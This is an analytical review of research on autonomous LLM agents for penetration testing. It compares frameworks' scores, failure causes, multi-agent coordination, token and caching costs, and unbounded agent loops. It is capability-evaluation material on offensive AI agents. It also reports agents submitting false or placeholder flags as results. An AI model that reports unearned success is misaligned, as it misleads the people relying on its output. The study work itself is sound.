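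The reviewers found that VulnBot could not make up for incomplete reconnaissance later because its phases run in a fixed order. If the first phase misses a page, nothing directs the scanner to examine it, and the exploitation planner cannot include it in an attack. Peng and colleagues consider this dependence a major reason for VulnBot's low score.

Challenge 022 requires an agent to combine several flaws, and neither of VulnBot's runs found all of them, which fits this explanation. But PentestGPT, H-Pentest and CHYing also missed at least one flaw in both of their runs, and none of them has VulnBot's three fixed phases, so incomplete discovery has other causes as well.

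VulnBot also failed for reasons unrelated to its phases. In challenge 014, it could not install a program it needed but issued the next command anyway. The operating system displayed a yes-or-no prompt, and the process hung because VulnBot had no way to answer it.

Frameworks without VulnBot's phases can have similar gaps. CHYing begins with a fixed reconnaissance script that does not search for hidden directories, so its adviser plans mainly around the starting page. In newmapta, the manager writes part of its plan before any agent has examined the target. That part lists general steps, such as gathering information and then looking for flaws, which the designers could have put in the instructions. Such a plan may reach the specialist intact and still be of little use.

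CTFSOLVER and SickHackShark let an agent explore the target before they plan. The reviewers judged the resulting plans to usually contain correct and useful guidance, though this exploration uses more resources than running a script.

### Three teams that did well

CTFSOLVER starts with an explorer that maps the website. Other agents use the results to suggest possible flaws, and the program gives different suggestions to workers that run in parallel. When one worker finds the flag, the program stops the rest. The workers barely depend on one another, so they need to share little information. A wrong suggestion also wastes only one worker's effort, whereas in CHYing it can misdirect the whole test.

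CTFSOLVER's use of workers resembles the three independent agents that did best in the David and Gervais experiment, and part of its advantage probably again comes from having more attempts. However, CTFSOLVER spreads its workers across several suspected flaws instead of having each one start from scratch.

Each CTFSOLVER worker has a narrow task and at most 30 rounds, so its context rarely overflows even though the framework cannot compress it. The reviewers found one exception, in challenge 088, where a single tool returned more text than the model could accept and the session crashed.

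CTFSOLVER also runs stored test scripts against every page it finds. One tests for the exact flaw in challenge 026. Without its knowledge base, CTFSOLVER failed that challenge in both runs, which accounts for the entire drop in its score from 88 to 84. The stored scripts therefore explain little of its lead over most other frameworks.

LuaN1aoAgent has more coordination, but handles it through two graphs kept outside the agents' conversations. The task graph records finished and remaining tasks, and the causal graph connects evidence to suspected and confirmed flaws. The executor works on one task at a time, a reflection agent reviews the result, and the planners revise the task graph. All of them can consult the same facts without relying on summaries passed from one agent to the next.

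LuaN1aoAgent scored highest on hard challenges but did worse than either plain coding agent on easy ones. In challenge 005, it often gained higher privileges and then tried to gain still more, without using important information it had collected from the home page during reconnaissance. Shared state can keep such information available, but an agent still has to recognise when it is relevant.

SickHackShark's agents write down important findings, and the program inserts these notes into the model's input at each call. Tinyctfer also writes notes but has to decide when to read them. SickHackShark scored 39 on medium challenges and Tinyctfer 24, while both scored 10 on hard ones. The medium result is consistent with automatic reinsertion being helpful, but the systems also differ in their agents, tools and compression methods.

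Challenge 022 tests these memories better because a system has to find several flaws and retain them long enough to combine them. In 10 of the 30 runs, the system did not find all the flaws. In 11 it found them but did not combine them, in 4 it tried to combine them and failed, and in 5 it succeeded. CTFSOLVER, LuaN1aoAgent, SickHackShark and the two baselines each succeeded once.

Peng and colleagues credit the success of LuaN1aoAgent and SickHackShark to their explicit records. They argue that the systems' failed runs also show the ability to combine flaws. SickHackShark combined the flaws but mistook its own test text for the flag. LuaN1aoAgent recorded that it needed to combine them, but early in the run it had mistaken a Python application for a PHP one.

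The two baselines, both plain coding agents, weaken this argument. Neither has a dedicated record of vulnerabilities like those in LuaN1aoAgent and SickHackShark, yet each completed the attack in one run and got partway in the other. The two teams with records also succeeded in two of four runs. The records may explain why these teams did better than most other frameworks, but there is no sign that the teams did better than the baselines.

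The same difficulty arises in challenge 066, where Peng and colleagues credit LuaN1aoAgent's causal graph with keeping several findings available. The Claude Code baseline also solved that challenge once, as did sub-agent-autopt, whose executor passes on too little information after a failure.

A stronger model reduced the need for these records. XBow-Competition, Tinyctfer and CyberStrikeAI solved challenge 022 reliably with Claude Opus 4.6, although none had done so with DeepSeek.

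### Single agents and teams in the ranking

Peng and colleagues conclude that single-agent frameworks do better than most multi-agent ones. They count XBow-Competition, Tinyctfer and CyberStrikeAI as single agents. These three average 67 points, compared with 51 for the ten multi-agent frameworks, and all rank in the top six.

But the two highest scores belong to teams. Only four frameworks beat both baselines, and three of those are teams: CTFSOLVER, LuaN1aoAgent and SickHackShark.

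Teams took the top two places, but this is weak evidence in their favour because ten of the 13 frameworks are teams. If the frameworks were in random order, teams would take both places 58% of the time. All three single agents finished in the top six, which is more surprising because it would happen only 7% of the time in a random order. Still, the 16-point gap between the two groups' average scores is only about 1.6 standard errors, because the teams' scores range from 18 to 88.

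That range is more informative than the averages because it shows that some teams did well when they divided the work, while others still did poorly. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to clear roles, few conflicts and good shared memory, not to the number of agents.

Another possible explanation is that single agents scored higher largely because most of them were built on well-made coding agents. XBow-Competition runs on Kimi CLI and Tinyctfer on Claude Code, both mature commercial products that already compress long histories well. These two systems and the two baselines average 71.5 points. CyberStrikeAI, the only single agent in the study not built on such a product, scored 55, close to the team average.

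Dhakal and colleagues provide independent evidence that this software matters. They compared three plain coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, using GPT-5 and the same spending limit. Averaged over two passes, Codex solved 67% of the XBOW challenges, OpenCode 53% and Pi 50%. All three were single agents, yet Codex's lead over each of the others was slightly larger than the 12-percentage-point difference between the average single agent and the average team in the study by Peng and colleagues. Codex also spent more than twice as much per pass, so its advantage may partly come from exploring for longer.

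A fair test of dividing the work among agents would compare a team with a single agent, both built on the same coding agent. XBow-Competition comes closest because it could call a subagent, but it never did when run with DeepSeek.

### How the label affects the result

Peng and colleagues classified XBow-Competition and CyberStrikeAI as single-agent systems because only one agent took part in the tests, although each system contains a second. CyberStrikeAI's summariser is supposed to run when the history approaches the model's context limit, but every test ended before then. XBow-Competition's subagent is meant for programming tasks, and the main agent never called it.

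They did not reclassify CTFSOLVER, although they describe its attack phase as closer to several single agents working in parallel than to a tightly coordinated team. The choice of rule makes a considerable difference:

| Rule | Single-agent frameworks | Their average | Average of the teams | Chance that all single agents reach the top six in a random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the agents in the design | Tinyctfer | 68 | 53 | 46% |
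| Count the agents that took part | Tinyctfer, XBow-Competition, CyberStrikeAI | 67 | 51 | 7% |
| Also treat parallel workers as single agents | The same three and CTFSOLVER | 72 | 47 | 2% |

The scores are the same under all three rules, and single agents have the higher average under each. But their place in the ranking is unremarkable under the first rule, while under the last it looks like strong evidence against teams.

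Counting only the agents that took part makes sense for a study of handoffs, because an idle agent cannot lose information. But it means that whether a system counts as a team depends on what happens during the test. A harder challenge could fill CyberStrikeAI's context and activate its summariser, so the system would count as a team on that run. Teams would then look worse only because difficult runs had been labelled as team runs.

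Whether a framework works as a single agent or a team can also depend on the model. XBow-Competition worked as a single agent with DeepSeek, but when Peng and colleagues ran it on Claude Opus 4.6, the main agent called the subagent on a few of the harder challenges. In challenge 018, the main agent identified the type of flaw and handed the attack to the subagent, which started without the earlier failed attempts in its context and succeeded. The framework's total score rose from 77 with DeepSeek to 99 with Opus, but most of that increase probably came from the stronger model, since the main agent used the subagent on so few challenges.

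### From a plausible cause to a tested one

Reading logs can show how a system fails, not just how often. Sub-agent-autopt has a low success rate, and its logs show that its planner repeats tasks after receiving an inadequate report. It is much harder to tell how many more challenges the system would have solved with a better report.

The weaker frameworks have several faults at once. CHYing discards old messages, has a memory tool that no agent can use, underuses one of its executors and begins with incomplete reconnaissance. It also reported false flags in 9 of the 22 challenges, which can end a test early. In challenge 014, one of its agents wrote a placeholder for the flag, and the monitoring program automatically submitted it. H-Pentest reported false flags in six challenges. Any of these faults could have lowered the systems' scores, and fixing one might only expose another.

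The reviewers would also need to know how often each fault occurs in successful runs. Pitre and colleagues found that most successful groups in their debates also made errors. Peng and colleagues give examples of coordination failures but seldom report how often these failures occurred in failed and successful runs. Unlike Cemri and colleagues, they also report no measure of agreement between reviewers.

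Hindsight can also influence the explanations. LuaN1aoAgent and CTFSOLVER each solved challenge 022 once. Peng and colleagues attribute LuaN1aoAgent's success to its design and CTFSOLVER's to coincidence, because one worker happened to pick up a clue that another had left. They may be right, since LuaN1aoAgent's other run also recorded the need to combine the flaws. But picking up that clue could equally be a benefit of running several workers against the same target, and it would take more runs to tell.

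Such judgements are easier to check against a fixed standard, such as the hand-made solutions of Bouchari and colleagues. Peng and colleagues' evidence is most precise for challenges 022 and 026, for which they defined stages of progress.

They also tested one suspected cause directly. Judging from the logs, lists of common passwords in Cruiser's knowledge base seemed to keep it from getting past simple login pages. When they removed the knowledge base, Cruiser's score rose from 42 to 57, a gain of seven successes. This is stronger evidence than the logs alone, but it isn't conclusive. Cruiser had completed a retrieval in only nine of its runs, so the retrieved material would have had to make most of those runs fail to explain the whole gain, and chance may have contributed. If the effect is real, much of Cruiser's low score had little to do with communication between its agents.

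Peng and colleagues ran no such test for the coordination failures, although small code changes would often be enough. Researchers could connect CHYing's memory tool, raise H-Pentest's limit from 6,400 to 50,000 tokens, reinsert Tinyctfer's notes automatically, or have the executor in sub-agent-autopt return the reason for each failure. They could then run the original and altered versions several times on the same challenges. If the altered version did not score higher, the fault, though real, was probably not the main limit on the system's performance.

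## Coded failures and comparisons across model generations

Peng and colleagues' reviewers described many faults but seldom counted how often each occurred. Deng and colleagues published such a count in February 2026, having used it to guide their design of PentestGPT v2. They also ran the same systems with older and newer backbone models to see how much a system's design still matters once the model improves.

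### Two kinds of failure in 200 runs

The study covered five systems. The original PentestGPT proposes commands to a human operator. AutoPT is a single agent that moves through fixed stages. PentestAgent and VulnBot are teams of specialist agents. Cochise, designed for Windows networks, pairs a planner with an executor. Each system ran with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on the XBOW web challenges, 13 single machines and GOAD, the simulated company network.

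Two researchers then independently coded 40 failed traces per system, without fixed categories, and settled disagreements by discussion. Unlike Cemri and colleagues, they report no measure of their agreement before discussion.

| Category | Failure | Share of traces | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap (42%) | Missing tool or wrong syntax | 26% | The agent cannot run the attack it has chosen |
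| | Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% | The agent does not understand a result or a technique |
| Complexity barrier (58%) | Context forgetting | 18% | A credential found early is gone when the agent needs it |
| | Premature commitment | 16% | The agent pursues one attack and misses easier ones |
| | Poor balance of exploration | 12% | The agent keeps gathering information and never attacks |
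| | Broken chain | 12% | Single stages succeed but the agent fails to connect them |

An agent has a capability gap when it describes the right attack but fails to carry it out. It hits a complexity barrier when it has used its tools successfully earlier in the run but loses track of the larger task. The shares of each failure type are rough. For example, context forgetting accounts for 36 traces, but its share is only accurate to within about five percentage points because of sampling error, so it may not be more common than premature commitment.

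Deng and colleagues treat capability gaps as an engineering problem and write that better tools resolve 68% of failures on XBOW. Their own tests show a smaller effect. When they gave PentestGPT the missing tool documentation, its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38%, which removed 15% of its failures. The full tool layer of PentestGPT v2 removed 30% of a basic agent's failures. An agent with the right tool can still fail at the next obstacle. Yu and colleagues describe a related problem, error cascading, in which a failure in early reconnaissance hides how well the agent would have done later. The 68% is therefore better read as the share of traces in which a tool or knowledge problem was the visible fault.

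### More steps, more chances to forget

The main cause of failure changes with the length of the attack. XBOW challenges typically take one to three steps, and capability gaps cause 68% of the failures. On GOAD, where an attack takes five to ten steps across several hosts, complexity barriers cause 79% of failures.

Part of this shift follows from the definitions, since an agent that needs only one step cannot forget an earlier credential or break a chain. The benchmarks also differ in target as well as length, since GOAD is a Windows network and XBOW is a set of separate web applications.

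The overall split of 42% to 58% depends on how many traces came from each benchmark. Deng and colleagues write that they sampled proportionally across benchmarks. If they had sampled in proportion to the number of targets, XBOW would have supplied 85% of the traces, and capability gaps would have made up at least 58% of the total. For capability gaps to make up only 42%, XBOW can have supplied at most 62% of the traces. A sample with more short challenges would have made capability gaps the larger category.

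The shares are also weak evidence of whether complexity barriers persist as tools improve. If better tools removed half of the capability gaps and affected nothing else, complexity barriers would rise from 58% to 73% of failures even though their number stayed the same.

### Forgetting with and without a handoff

Forty of the 200 traces came from AutoPT, which has no second agent, so a credential lost between reconnaissance and exploitation in those traces is not a handoff failure, even if it resembles one. Another 40 came from PentestGPT, which is hard to classify as single-agent or multi-agent because it uses separate model sessions to plan the test, write the commands and condense the output.

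Deng and colleagues do not break the failures down by system. AutoPT, the single agent, produced 40 traces, so it could account for all 36 cases of forgetting or for none. The 18% is therefore only an upper limit on the share of traces in which a handoff caused the forgetting. To estimate the actual share, a coder would have to check whether each forgotten credential was lost at a handoff or reached the exploitation agent and was ignored.

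Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, came closer to making this distinction. They used a newer, autonomous version of PentestGPT in which a Supervisor picks one task at a time and an Executor carries it out. Both start every call with an empty history, and a database keeps exact excerpts of tool output. The Supervisor normally receives only recent observations and those that open tasks depend on, so an old finding can be in the database but missing from the Supervisor's input.

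To counter this, the researchers gave the Supervisor notes on everything the system had already examined. With Claude Opus 4.8, the system solved three practice machines in every admitted run, both with and without the notes. On one machine, the Supervisor consulted the notes in more than half of its decisions. But no run without notes repeated a discovery task with the same objective, so there was no memory loss for the notes to correct. The attacks on these machines were too short to test whether the notes would help in a longer attack.

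Lovelace and colleagues reviewed three runs in which an earlier version of PentestGPT, using the open model Kimi K2.5, stalled. In one, the model repeated an analysis at least three times as though it had never done it. It later recovered a useful clue but misread it, and spent the rest of the run following the misreading. In all three runs, the model kept trying variations of a failing approach even though it had evidence for a better one. Deng and colleagues' scheme apparently gives each trace one label, since the category shares add up to 100%. Under that scheme, the run with the repeated analysis could count as forgetting or as something else, depending on which fault the coder considered decisive.

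### Role separation as a workaround

Deng and colleagues argue that most existing designs compensate for weaknesses of older models. Summaries make up for small context windows, and document retrieval makes up for poor knowledge of security tools. They argue that separate roles help models that cannot follow long instructions, but that newer models can follow a complex prompt without having it split up. If they are right, the differences between designs should shrink as models improve.

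A survey by He and colleagues gives a similar account of the field's history, in which each new architecture addressed a particular weakness and the latest systems train the model itself through reinforcement learning. Deng is also an author of that survey, so it is not independent support.

The main evidence is the share of XBOW challenges each system solved. The last two columns come from a later experiment in the same paper, which used models that reason at length before answering.

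| System | Design | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | Assistant to a human operator | 27% | 42% | 53% | 54% |
| AutoPT | One agent | 28% | 40% | 50% | 51% |
| PentestAgent | Team | 34% | 49% | 61% | 60% |
| VulnBot | Team | 39% | 45% | 56% | 58% |
| Cochise | Planner and executor | 34% | 43% | – | – |
| Gap between best and worst | | 12 points | 9 points | 11 points | 9 points |
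| Average lead of the two specialist teams over AutoPT | | 8.5 points | 7 points | 8.5 points | 8 points |

Deng and colleagues emphasise the relative spread, which is the gap between the highest and lowest scores divided by the lowest score. It falls from 44% with GPT-4o to 22.5% with GPT-5. The gap itself narrows only from 12 points to 9, and most of the relative decline comes from the higher scores with GPT-5. Had the gap stayed at 12 points, the relative spread would still have dropped to 30%. The relative difference in failures barely changed, with the best system failing on 16% fewer challenges than the worst with GPT-4o and 15% fewer with GPT-5.

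Chance could also explain the three-point change. In the later experiment, the standard deviation of scores between trials was about 2 points. With that much variation, the difference between two gaps has a standard error of about 4 points. The gap did not narrow further with GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5.

The results on the 13 single machines don't support the argument either. The paper reports that the systems compromised 4 to 6 machines with GPT-4o and 7 to 8 with GPT-5, but the GPT-5 range omits Cochise, which still compromised only 4. With Cochise included, the gap between the best and worst systems grew from two machines to four.

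The lead of the two specialist teams over AutoPT is more direct evidence about role separation, and it stayed between 7 and 8.5 points across these four models. If separate roles mainly helped weak models, the lead should have shrunk as the models improved. However, AutoPT is only one single agent, and not a strong one. PentestGPT v2, also a single agent, solved 85% with GPT-5.2. Dhakal and colleagues obtained 79.8% with the same model and plain Codex, against 61% for the best of the older systems. The two studies used different budgets and slightly different copies of the challenges, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap of almost 19 points. The teams' steady lead may therefore reflect how poorly AutoPT's software uses its model.

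The choice of model matters more than the choice among these five designs. The weakest system with GPT-5 solved more challenges than the strongest with the now outdated GPT-4o. Plain Codex solved 67% of the challenges with GPT-5 and 92% with GPT-5.5. Dhakal and colleagues also raised the spending limit from $0.75 to $5 per challenge, but GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the 104 challenges for less than $0.75 each, compared with 70 for GPT-5.

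In Dhakal and colleagues' comparison with specialised systems, MAPTA led the plain agent by 9.6 points with GPT-5, and PentestGPT v2 led it by 5.2 points with GPT-5.2. The smaller lead with the newer model does not show that role separation is becoming less useful, because the two systems differ and only MAPTA divides the work among agents.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), a study of office software, offers better support for the workaround view. It compared a single agent with a planner and an executor that had the same model and tools. The paper reports that the planner helped modestly with weaker models, while the single agent remained competitive and cheaper throughout. On one platform, 13 of the 24 tasks on which the planner helped were hard ones with several dependent subtasks. The paper concludes that dividing the work mainly compensates for a model's difficulty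 with complex tasks. A penetration test of a network consists largely of dependent subtasks, so models may need to be stronger there before they can do without a planner.

Anthropic found a similar change in a simulation of the 2017 Equifax breach. Claude Sonnet 3.5 could complete the attack only with Incalmo, a toolkit that turns scanning and movement between hosts into single commands. Sonnet 4.5 completed it with ordinary command-line tools in two of five trials. But on five of nine test networks, it made no meaningful progress without the toolkit. The newer model could do some of the technical work that the toolkit did, which is different from doing the work of a second agent.

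### Planning and memory in stronger models

Deng and colleagues attribute four problems to the task itself: planning over ten or more steps, deciding when to stop exploring, judging how difficult an attack is, and keeping facts outside the context window. An agent needs some way to handle these however capable its model is. This supports using search methods and external records, and PentestGPT v2 has both without using a team of agents. It supports role separation only if a separate planner handles these problems better than a single agent with the same records.

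Happe and Cito (2026), in *Cochise*, offer a little evidence that managing a long-term plan may help agents get beyond initial access. Their planner keeps the plan and starts a new executor for each task. The executor returns a summary and is then discarded. In pilot runs on GOAD, a minimal coding agent without such long-term management gained initial access but did not continue to a multistage compromise. Cochise took over all three of the network's Windows domains in three of five runs with each of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Happe and Cito present the pilot runs as an observation about one agent and one model, and they expect models to need less support as they improve.

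They also give reasons to keep such a structure regardless of how well the strongest models perform. Some clients need small models that run on their own machines, and these models benefit more from explicit support. Separate functions make it easier to trace spending in the logs. A program between the agent and the network can block dangerous actions, although it could also do so for a single agent.

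A separate planner can itself get stuck. Lovelace and colleagues ran their Supervisor and Executor with Claude Opus 5 on Enigma, a Hack The Box machine that needs a longer attack. All three runs used up their 60 decisions without gaining access. In each run, the Supervisor created 24 to 26 tasks to list what was running and 27 to 32 to test it, and in two runs it never ordered an attack. It kept dividing the same two services into smaller questions. No two tasks had the same objective, so it was not repeating work it had forgotten.

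The failures in these runs fit Deng and colleagues' category of poor balance between exploration and attack, and they occurred in a much newer model. The design may have contributed, because the Supervisor can add only one task per decision and must assign it immediately. Opus 5 did not attempt Enigma alone, so the runs do not establish whether the model or the division of work caused the failures.

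Planning was also the leading explanation in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi et al., 2026), which diagnosed four models from late 2025. The study collected five votes on the main reason for each outcome in two multi-stage scenarios. When the models worked fully autonomously, planning and strategy received the most votes in five of seven complete diagnoses and tied for the most in a sixth. Seven diagnoses give only an indication, but the result matches what Lovelace and colleagues saw.

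Contrary evidence suggests that models are getting better at long tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular. Older models soon stopped benefiting from larger token budgets because they lost track of the state of the task or failed to recover from mistakes. Models released around November 2025 could benefit from 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A program that compressed the models' history helped them. AISI could not say exactly how much the program contributed, but models with the same type of support gained different amounts from a larger budget.

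Even so, realistic targets remain difficult. In *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31.7% on tasks that begin after the first break-in and spread across internal networks. Concrete hints, including the names of known flaws, raised this to 46.3%. The same combination solves 92% of XBOW, so a nearly perfect XBOW score is poor evidence that complexity barriers have disappeared.

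### Agents that start their own subagents

The newest coding agents can divide their work without a designer assigning roles in advance. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) describes how the main agent in Claude Code starts a subagent with its own context window, tools and instructions, then receives its result. This is still a handoff, but the model determines whether it happens.

Models differ greatly in how often they delegate to subagents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents large collections of files to review, including one for a security audit, and neither required nor prohibited subagents. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable in 44, while Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's Codex never did. In accounting tasks, *APEX-Accounting* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its runs. The paper attributes heavy delegation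 to a model's preference. The models that delegated most were not the ones that gained from the software that enabled delegation, so how often a new model delegates does not show whether delegation helps.

*Singularity-Bench* (2026) compared optional and required delegation on a task scored by income per hour of processor time. Neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6.1 Sol started any subagents when delegation was optional. When they had to assign at least five tasks to subagents, Opus 5.5 raised its income from $7.31 to $10.32, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09. GPT-6.1 Sol made its main agent a bottleneck by reserving all work on the graphics processors for it. The main agent spent 28% of its tool calls on coordination and completed 8 full-length tests instead of 21. Each comparison had only one run on each side, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

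In programming, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that Opus 5.5 scored higher with subagents than without on two large projects, 81.3 to 78.4 and 91.5 to 81.3, at about twice the cost. On another set of tasks, a team scored lower than a single agent, 90.5 to 94.4, because on one task it left out helper code that the tests import. In extended runs, teams lost more tests than a single agent when an edit broke code that was closely tied to other code. Agents that attack a network could have similar trouble if one changes a password or crashes a service that another depends on, but none of these experiments involved a penetration test.

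The programming study also tried clearing a single Codex agent's context during long runs. This sped up the agent's early progress and, on one task, closed most of its gap to the team. Much of the subagents' benefit on that task came from their fresh context windows, which a single agent can have without dividing the work into roles.

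## What coordination costs, and what stops a loop

A fresh context window saves money as well as space. The program resends the run's whole history with every model call, and the provider charges for all of it, so the last steps of a long run cost far more than the first. Splitting the run among agents avoids part of that cost but adds handoffs, manager calls and repeated steps.

### One long history or three short ones

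Suppose an agent's first call contains b input tokens, made up of its instructions, its tool descriptions and the task. Each later call contains g more tokens than the one before, because the program has added a command and its output. Call number k then has b + (k − 1)g input tokens, and T calls together have

bT + gT(T − 1)/2

In an example from Peng and colleagues, two early calls contain 10,000 and 11,000 tokens. If the first call contains 10,000 tokens (b) and each later call contains 1,000 more than the one before (g), 60 steps use 600,000 + 1,770,000 tokens, or 2.37 million.

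Three agents that each start with an empty history and take 20 steps use 390,000 tokens each, or 1.17 million together, not counting handoffs. This saves about half the tokens, all of it from the second term of the formula. The first term stays at 600,000 however many agents share the steps, so splitting saves little when instructions and tool descriptions make up most of each call. The saving also doesn't depend on separate roles, since a single agent that replaced its history with a short summary after every 20 steps would use about the same number of tokens.

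The saving is gone once each of the three agents repeats about 12 steps beyond the original 20. At 31 steps per agent, the team uses 2.33 million tokens, and at 32 it uses 2.45 million.

With manager calls, the team reaches that point after fewer repeated steps. A manager that makes 20 calls, with the same starting context and growth, adds 390,000 tokens. Handoff text stays in the receiver's context, so the provider charges for it again at every later step. If the second and third specialists each receive a 2,000-token summary, the two summaries add 80,000 tokens over 20 steps per specialist. With the manager and the summaries included, the team becomes more expensive than the single agent if each specialist repeats eight steps.

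### What caching changes

These totals overstate the bill because providers now charge much less for input they have recently processed. With prompt caching, the provider stores the processed prompt, and if the next call begins with exactly the same text, the provider reads that part from the cache. This works well for an agent's growing history, since each call begins with the whole previous one.

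According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, caching text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Reading it from the cache costs 10% of the normal price on most models, 5% on Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.2. The read prices in Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching* work out at 5% of the normal price for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 25% for Grok 4.7.

In the example, the single agent stores 69,000 tokens over its run and reads 2.30 million from the cache. The three agents store 87,000, because each has its own instructions, and read 1.08 million. The table converts both into the number of ordinary input tokens that would cost the same, using Anthropic's price for storage. It leaves out the manager and the handoffs.

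| Price of reading cached input | Single agent | Three agents | Saving from splitting | Repeated steps per agent that cancel the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | 2,370,000 | 1,170,000 | 51% | 12 |
| 10% of the normal price | 316,000 | 217,000 | 31% | 8 |
| 5% | 201,000 | 163,000 | 19% | 5 |
| 2.5% | 144,000 | 136,000 | 6% | 2 |

On Fable 5.2, the input would cost $18.96 for the single agent and $9.36 for the team without caching, but $1.15 and $1.09 with it. A six-cent saving is hardly a reason to divide a test among agents. Context forgetting is still a reason, because caching makes a long history cheaper but no easier for the model to use.

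The table assumes that every call's history is already in the cache. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured smaller cost savings, 41% to 80%, in long agent tasks with four models, whereas the table implies 87% for a single agent even at the 10% price. Output tokens, which caching does not make cheaper, may explain part of the difference. The paper also found that caching the full context can slow an agent down, because new tool results trigger further cache writes.

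Cache expiry is a particular problem in penetration tests because a scan can easily take longer than five minutes. If the single agent's cache expires near the end of its run, the next call has to store about 69,000 tokens again. On Fable 5.2, that call alone costs 60% as much as an entire uninterrupted run. A manager that waits 20 minutes for each specialist has to store its context again at every handoff, although that context is usually shorter. Anthropic also offers a one-hour cache, with storage at twice the normal input price.

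Summarising or trimming an agent's history also removes much of the caching discount on the next call, because the text after the change no longer matches the stored version.

### Calls, tokens and time in practice

Peng and colleagues recorded model calls, tokens and time for runs that solved a challenge. Single agents generally made fewer calls, but their contexts kept growing. On medium challenges with DeepSeek, the single agent XBow-Competition averaged 47 calls and 1.52 million tokens. The team CTFSOLVER averaged 111 calls and 1.54 million tokens, which is less than half as many tokens per call.

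The formula fits the single agent well. With b = 10,000 and g = 1,000, it predicts 1.55 million tokens for 47 calls. On easy challenges it predicts 0.70 million for 29 calls, and XBow-Competition used 0.68 million. The match is partly luck, because growth per step depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.6, the same framework used 1.10 million tokens in 26 calls on medium challenges, nearly twice the prediction. CTFSOLVER used 0.56 million with Opus, so the team had a large token advantage with that model but none with the other.

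A low token count can also be a bad sign. CHYing and H-Pentest used few tokens, which Peng and colleagues attribute to short runs on mostly easy challenges and to memory that kept too little information.

Sub-agent-autopt made by far the most model calls on easy and medium challenges. In its one solved run on a hard challenge, it made 801 tool calls, while SickHackShark averaged 506. Much of this was coordination overhead, because the planner kept assigning nearly the same task.

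SickHackShark uses many tokens for a different reason. Its developers built it on DeepAgents, a toolkit that adds about 7,000 tokens of tool descriptions to each call's context and encourages agents to keep rereading long report files. Over 60 calls, the descriptions alone would add 420,000 tokens. A single agent built on DeepAgents would have the same overhead.

The frameworks differ even more in how long they take. Each was run 18 times at each of the two difficulty levels below, and the averages include only solved runs.

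| System | Easy: average time | Easy: runs solved | Medium: average time | Medium: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 141 s | 18 | 612 s | 14 |
| Cruiser | 237 s | 9 | 295 s | 8 |
| Kimi CLI (baseline) | 321 s | 16 | 1,042 s | 13 |
| Claude Code (baseline) | 409 s | 14 | 670 s | 12 |
| Tinyctfer | 683 s | 17 | 551 s | 8 |
| SickHackShark | 1,142 s | 14 | 2,061 s | 13 |
| sub-agent-autopt | 2,929 s | 9 | 2,482 s | 3 |
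| LuaN1aoAgent | 3,261 s | 13 | 3,244 s | 14 |
| VulnBot | 3,425 s | 9 | 4,502 s | 3 |
| newmapta | 4,037 s | 15 | 8,757 s | 8 |

CTFSOLVER's lead is uncertain because another table in the paper lists its average time on easy challenges as 324 seconds, with the same model and number of successes. Still, its parallel workers probably save time.

Communication between agents is not the main reason the two slowest frameworks, newmapta and VulnBot, are slow. Peng and colleagues attribute newmapta's slowness to CrewAI, the general toolkit it runs on. VulnBot made far fewer model calls than sub-agent-autopt but took longer, partly because it opens a new remote connection each time it executes commands. When a command hangs waiting for an answer, VulnBot also waits up to 120 seconds before continuing with the remaining commands. Ten such commands could add 20 minutes, and a single agent with the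 same connection and time limit would be delayed just as long.

Counting only solved runs distorts the comparison. Tinyctfer and sub-agent-autopt look faster on medium challenges than on easy ones, most likely because they solved only the medium challenges that suited them. The averages also leave out failed runs. Sub-agent-autopt solved 3 of its 18 medium runs and CTFSOLVER solved 14. If failed runs took as long as solved ones, sub-agent-autopt would need about 14,900 seconds per success and CTFSOLVER about 790. The ratio between their times would grow from 4 to 19. David and Gervais's cost per validated finding avoids this distortion because it includes failed runs.

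### How a loop keeps going

A delegation loop continues when one part of a system keeps sending work back and nothing limits how often. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops without such a limit. Their program traced each path by which a result could trigger another model call, tool call or agent, then checked whether an effective limit covered the whole path. They confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects by manual review.

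Retries were the largest group, with 17 loops. In a project called LiteRAG, for example, a planner asks the model for a plan and a program tries to read the reply. If the program can't read it, it ignores the error and asks again, so a model that keeps giving badly formatted replies can make the loop run indefinitely. Another 14 loops were conversations between agents with no limit on turns, and five involved delegation, evaluators or restarted agents. Most of the 68 could therefore occur in a system with only one agent.

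Hou and colleagues found loops in the projects' code that could run forever, but did not show that any had done so. Only 0.7% of the projects contained such a loop. The true share of systems that can get stuck is probably higher, because the method cannot detect agents that keep acting without getting closer to their goal, a failure that isn't visible in the code.

Uninformative failure reports cause this kind of loop. Suppose a planner orders a test of a login page. The executor fails because the server requires a code from an earlier page, but it reports only that the test failed. The planner has almost the same information as before, so it gives almost the same order. The executor starts with an empty history and makes the same mistake.

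A full history can also lead to redundant tasks. Li and colleagues argue that when an agent fails repeatedly within one task, it fixates on that line of attack until it drifts from the goal and invents unnecessary work. They report seeing this often in PentestGPT v2 and Claude Code. In their own system, MazeRunner, the Reviewer can break the cycle by identifying the missing condition. In the login example, the planner would then order a task to fetch the code first.

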